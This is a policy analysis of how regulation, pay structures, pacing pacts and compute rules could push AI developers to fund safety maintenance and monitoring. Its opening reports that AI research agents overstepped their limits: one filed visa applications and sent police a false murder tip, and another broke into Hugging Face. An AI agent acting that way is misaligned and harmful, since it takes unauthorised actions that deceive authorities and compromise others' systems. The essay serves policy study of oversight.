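The task force was reacting to Anthropic's disclosure that one of its research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic apparently discovered this months later, when it reviewed its logs. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites.

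When companies have a duty to report incidents, they can be punished for looking for them. Anthropic was publicly rebuked after it searched its logs, while a developer that never searches has nothing to report. To encourage maintenance, the rules would need to be more lenient about incidents a company discovers on its own than about those outsiders discover first. They could also require companies to keep logs and search them at set intervals.

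### Pay that depends on later results

Neglect can hurt a company without hurting the manager responsible. If managers expect three-quarters of the failures they cause to come to light after they have moved on, they will act as if *c* were 0.005 instead of 0.02, and their preferred share for upkeep will be 7% instead of 14%. Deferred pay, which a company holds back for several years, and clawbacks, which let it reclaim money it has already paid, can realign managers' interests with the company's.

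Suppose skipping a year of upkeep would add $200,000 to a manager's bonus and create a 30% chance of a serious failure within three years. If the manager receives the bonus at once and has no pay at risk, the manager gains by skipping the work. If a failure during those three years would cost the manager $1 million in pay, the expected loss is $300,000, which exceeds the bonus and makes doing the work the better choice.

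Banking regulators adopted this idea after the financial crisis of 2008. EU rules make banks defer at least 40% of the bonuses of senior staff and others who take large risks, generally for four years or more. US stock exchanges require listed companies to reclaim executives' bonuses when the accounts they were based on turn out to be wrong. But neglected maintenance is harder to define than an accounting error. If a company has to admit to a failure before it can reclaim anyone's bonus, its managers have another reason to hide failures.

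Technology companies already defer a good deal of pay by granting employees shares that vest over several years. This encourages employees to think further ahead, but the shares' value rises with growth and isn't reduced by harm that the company never has to pay for. A deferred bonus that depends on avoiding safety failures would be more useful, particularly if an outside assessor decided whether a failure had occurred.

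### Agreements to slow down

An agreed limit on the pace of advancement reduces *b*, because developers that can't exceed it get less from each extra dollar they spend on advancing. In the toy model, halving *b* raises the best share for maintenance from 14% to 20%. Such a limit could matter more in practice, since most of the pressure to hurry in Gan's race model came from the commercial advantage of arriving early.

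Every serious competitor has to join a pact for it to work, and the number of competitors can grow. In October 2026, Meta announced that its Muse Wonder model had reached the frontier, which added one more company that would have to join. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel. Government approval would reduce that risk.

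Pacing also limits only some of the ways a company can grow. A company that cannot train a bigger model may spend its money on winning customers for its existing models, and every new customer adds to the maintenance work. If an agreement limited training but did not cover monitoring, maintenance could be left with the same share of resources and more work to do.

### Setting the share by rule

Instead of offering incentives, a regulator could require developers to spend a minimum share of their resources on maintenance. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers suggested in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use, and the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power. But a developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction would keep the advantage of spending less. In the toy model, a foreign rival that spent 14% on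 maintenance while regulated developers had to spend 28% would roughly double in size relative to them in ten years.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the extra computing power should come from. The model covers one lab over the same future period as Gan's race model. At full speed, the lab gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. As before, the period at this speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined here as people losing control of AI.

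A regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe but accepts two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, and no advance in capability can arrive more than 12 months late. If all the computing power added to safety comes from customers and the shares stay constant, customers' share drops to about 35% and safety's rises to almost 15%. A version that gives safety more computing power early in the period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%.

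Taking the computing power from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before dangerous capabilities arrive, but it also delays the point when research no longer needs its processors and customers could use them. Gan finds that which source is cheaper depends on how much of that freed capacity customers could actually use.

| Customers' share of computing power after the period | Reduction in hazard per unit of lost service, if customers pay | If capability research pays |
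|---|---|---|
| 95%, because they can use everything research frees | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45%, because they can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources break even at a customer share of 63.5%. The answer also changes if the lab starts with more than about 64% of its computing power in research. Gan cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking resources for safety work from capability research sets the lab back less, even if customers could use everything this freed.

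These results depend on Gan's assumptions about the chance of catastrophe (75%), the shares (50%, 5% and 45%) and the effect of extra spending. In the model, half of all safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns, so almost tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36%.

The model is also about research, not upkeep. In the main version, safety knowledge never wears out, which is one reason early spending works so well. But a developer cannot do next year's monitoring in advance, so a rule for upkeep would need a steady share of resources, or one that rose with the number of models and customers.

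Enforcing any minimum is difficult. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. Monitoring may be easier to verify, because an inspector can check whether it covers the required systems. A target set in computing power also leaves out the people who investigate what the monitors flag, so a developer could meet the target while their backlog grew.

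### Upkeep that improves the product

Some safety work slows a developer's growth only a little because customers want the result. Staff who read an AI agent's logs for dangerous behaviour will also find ordinary bugs, and a company that uses the agent to manage its accounts will pay for one that stays within its instructions. If these benefits restore half the growth lost to maintenance, the best maintenance share in the expanding case rises from 14% to 20% without any new law. The reactors that had to sell their power were an extreme example, since the same work kept them safe and running.

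Governments and large customers can increase the overlap between safety maintenance and what helps a company compete. If a hospital or bank refuses to buy a model without evidence of recent retesting, retesting becomes a selling point.

Commercial upkeep only partly overlaps with safety work. Buyers care about failures that would hurt them, so a developer guided by sales will do plenty of work on reliability and less on preventing strangers from using the model as a weapon. Buyers' preferences can even favor less safe behavior, as when ChatGPT's users preferred the more sycophantic version. Safety research that makes models more capable also complicates regulation. In Gan's model, it changes the cost of a safety rule, and so which rules a regulator can justify before it knows how large the effect will be.

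### Upkeep on paper

Any measure of upkeep gives developers a reason to raise their score without doing more upkeep. A company required to spend a minimum amount on safety can reclassify ordinary engineering as safety work, and a company required to publish its procedures can write ones that nobody follows. California tries to prevent the second problem by penalising large developers that break their own published frameworks, but the penalties also make a vague framework safer to publish than a demanding one.

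The danger is greater when publishing safety reports helps protect a developer from lawsuits. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit when people could sue developers over very large harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would qualify for this protection if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The reports would make some neglect easier to see, but the bill would lower *c* for neglect that was careless but not reckless.

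Performance tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. An inspector could send a known attack to a deployed model without warning and time how long the developer took to notice and respond. The week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face break-in is an accidental measurement of this kind. Repeating such tests every few months would show whether upkeep was getting better or worse, regardless of how much the company budgeted for it.

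### Rules that protect established companies

Critics also suspect that leading developers favour safety rules because the rules would hurt their competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that large US labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode their commercial advantage. A self-interested warning can still be correct, so the motive does not settle whether a rule is needed, but it is a good reason to look closely at who would bear the rule's cost.

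Fixed costs are the main concern. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 20% of a $100 million budget but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one. Duties that grow with a developer's size reduce this problem, and California's law applies its main requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Liability can favor small companies, because a company with few assets has less to lose in court than a rich one. Requiring every developer to carry insurance would correct that but add another fixed cost for small companies.

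The toy model suggests that protecting established developers would have mixed effects on maintenance. In a saturated market, when a developer's risk of being displaced falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best share of resources for it to spend on maintenance rises from 16% to 29%. But customers with no alternative can't leave a developer that neglects maintenance, which lowers *c*. If *c* also fell from 0.02 to 0.005, the best share would drop back to 18%.
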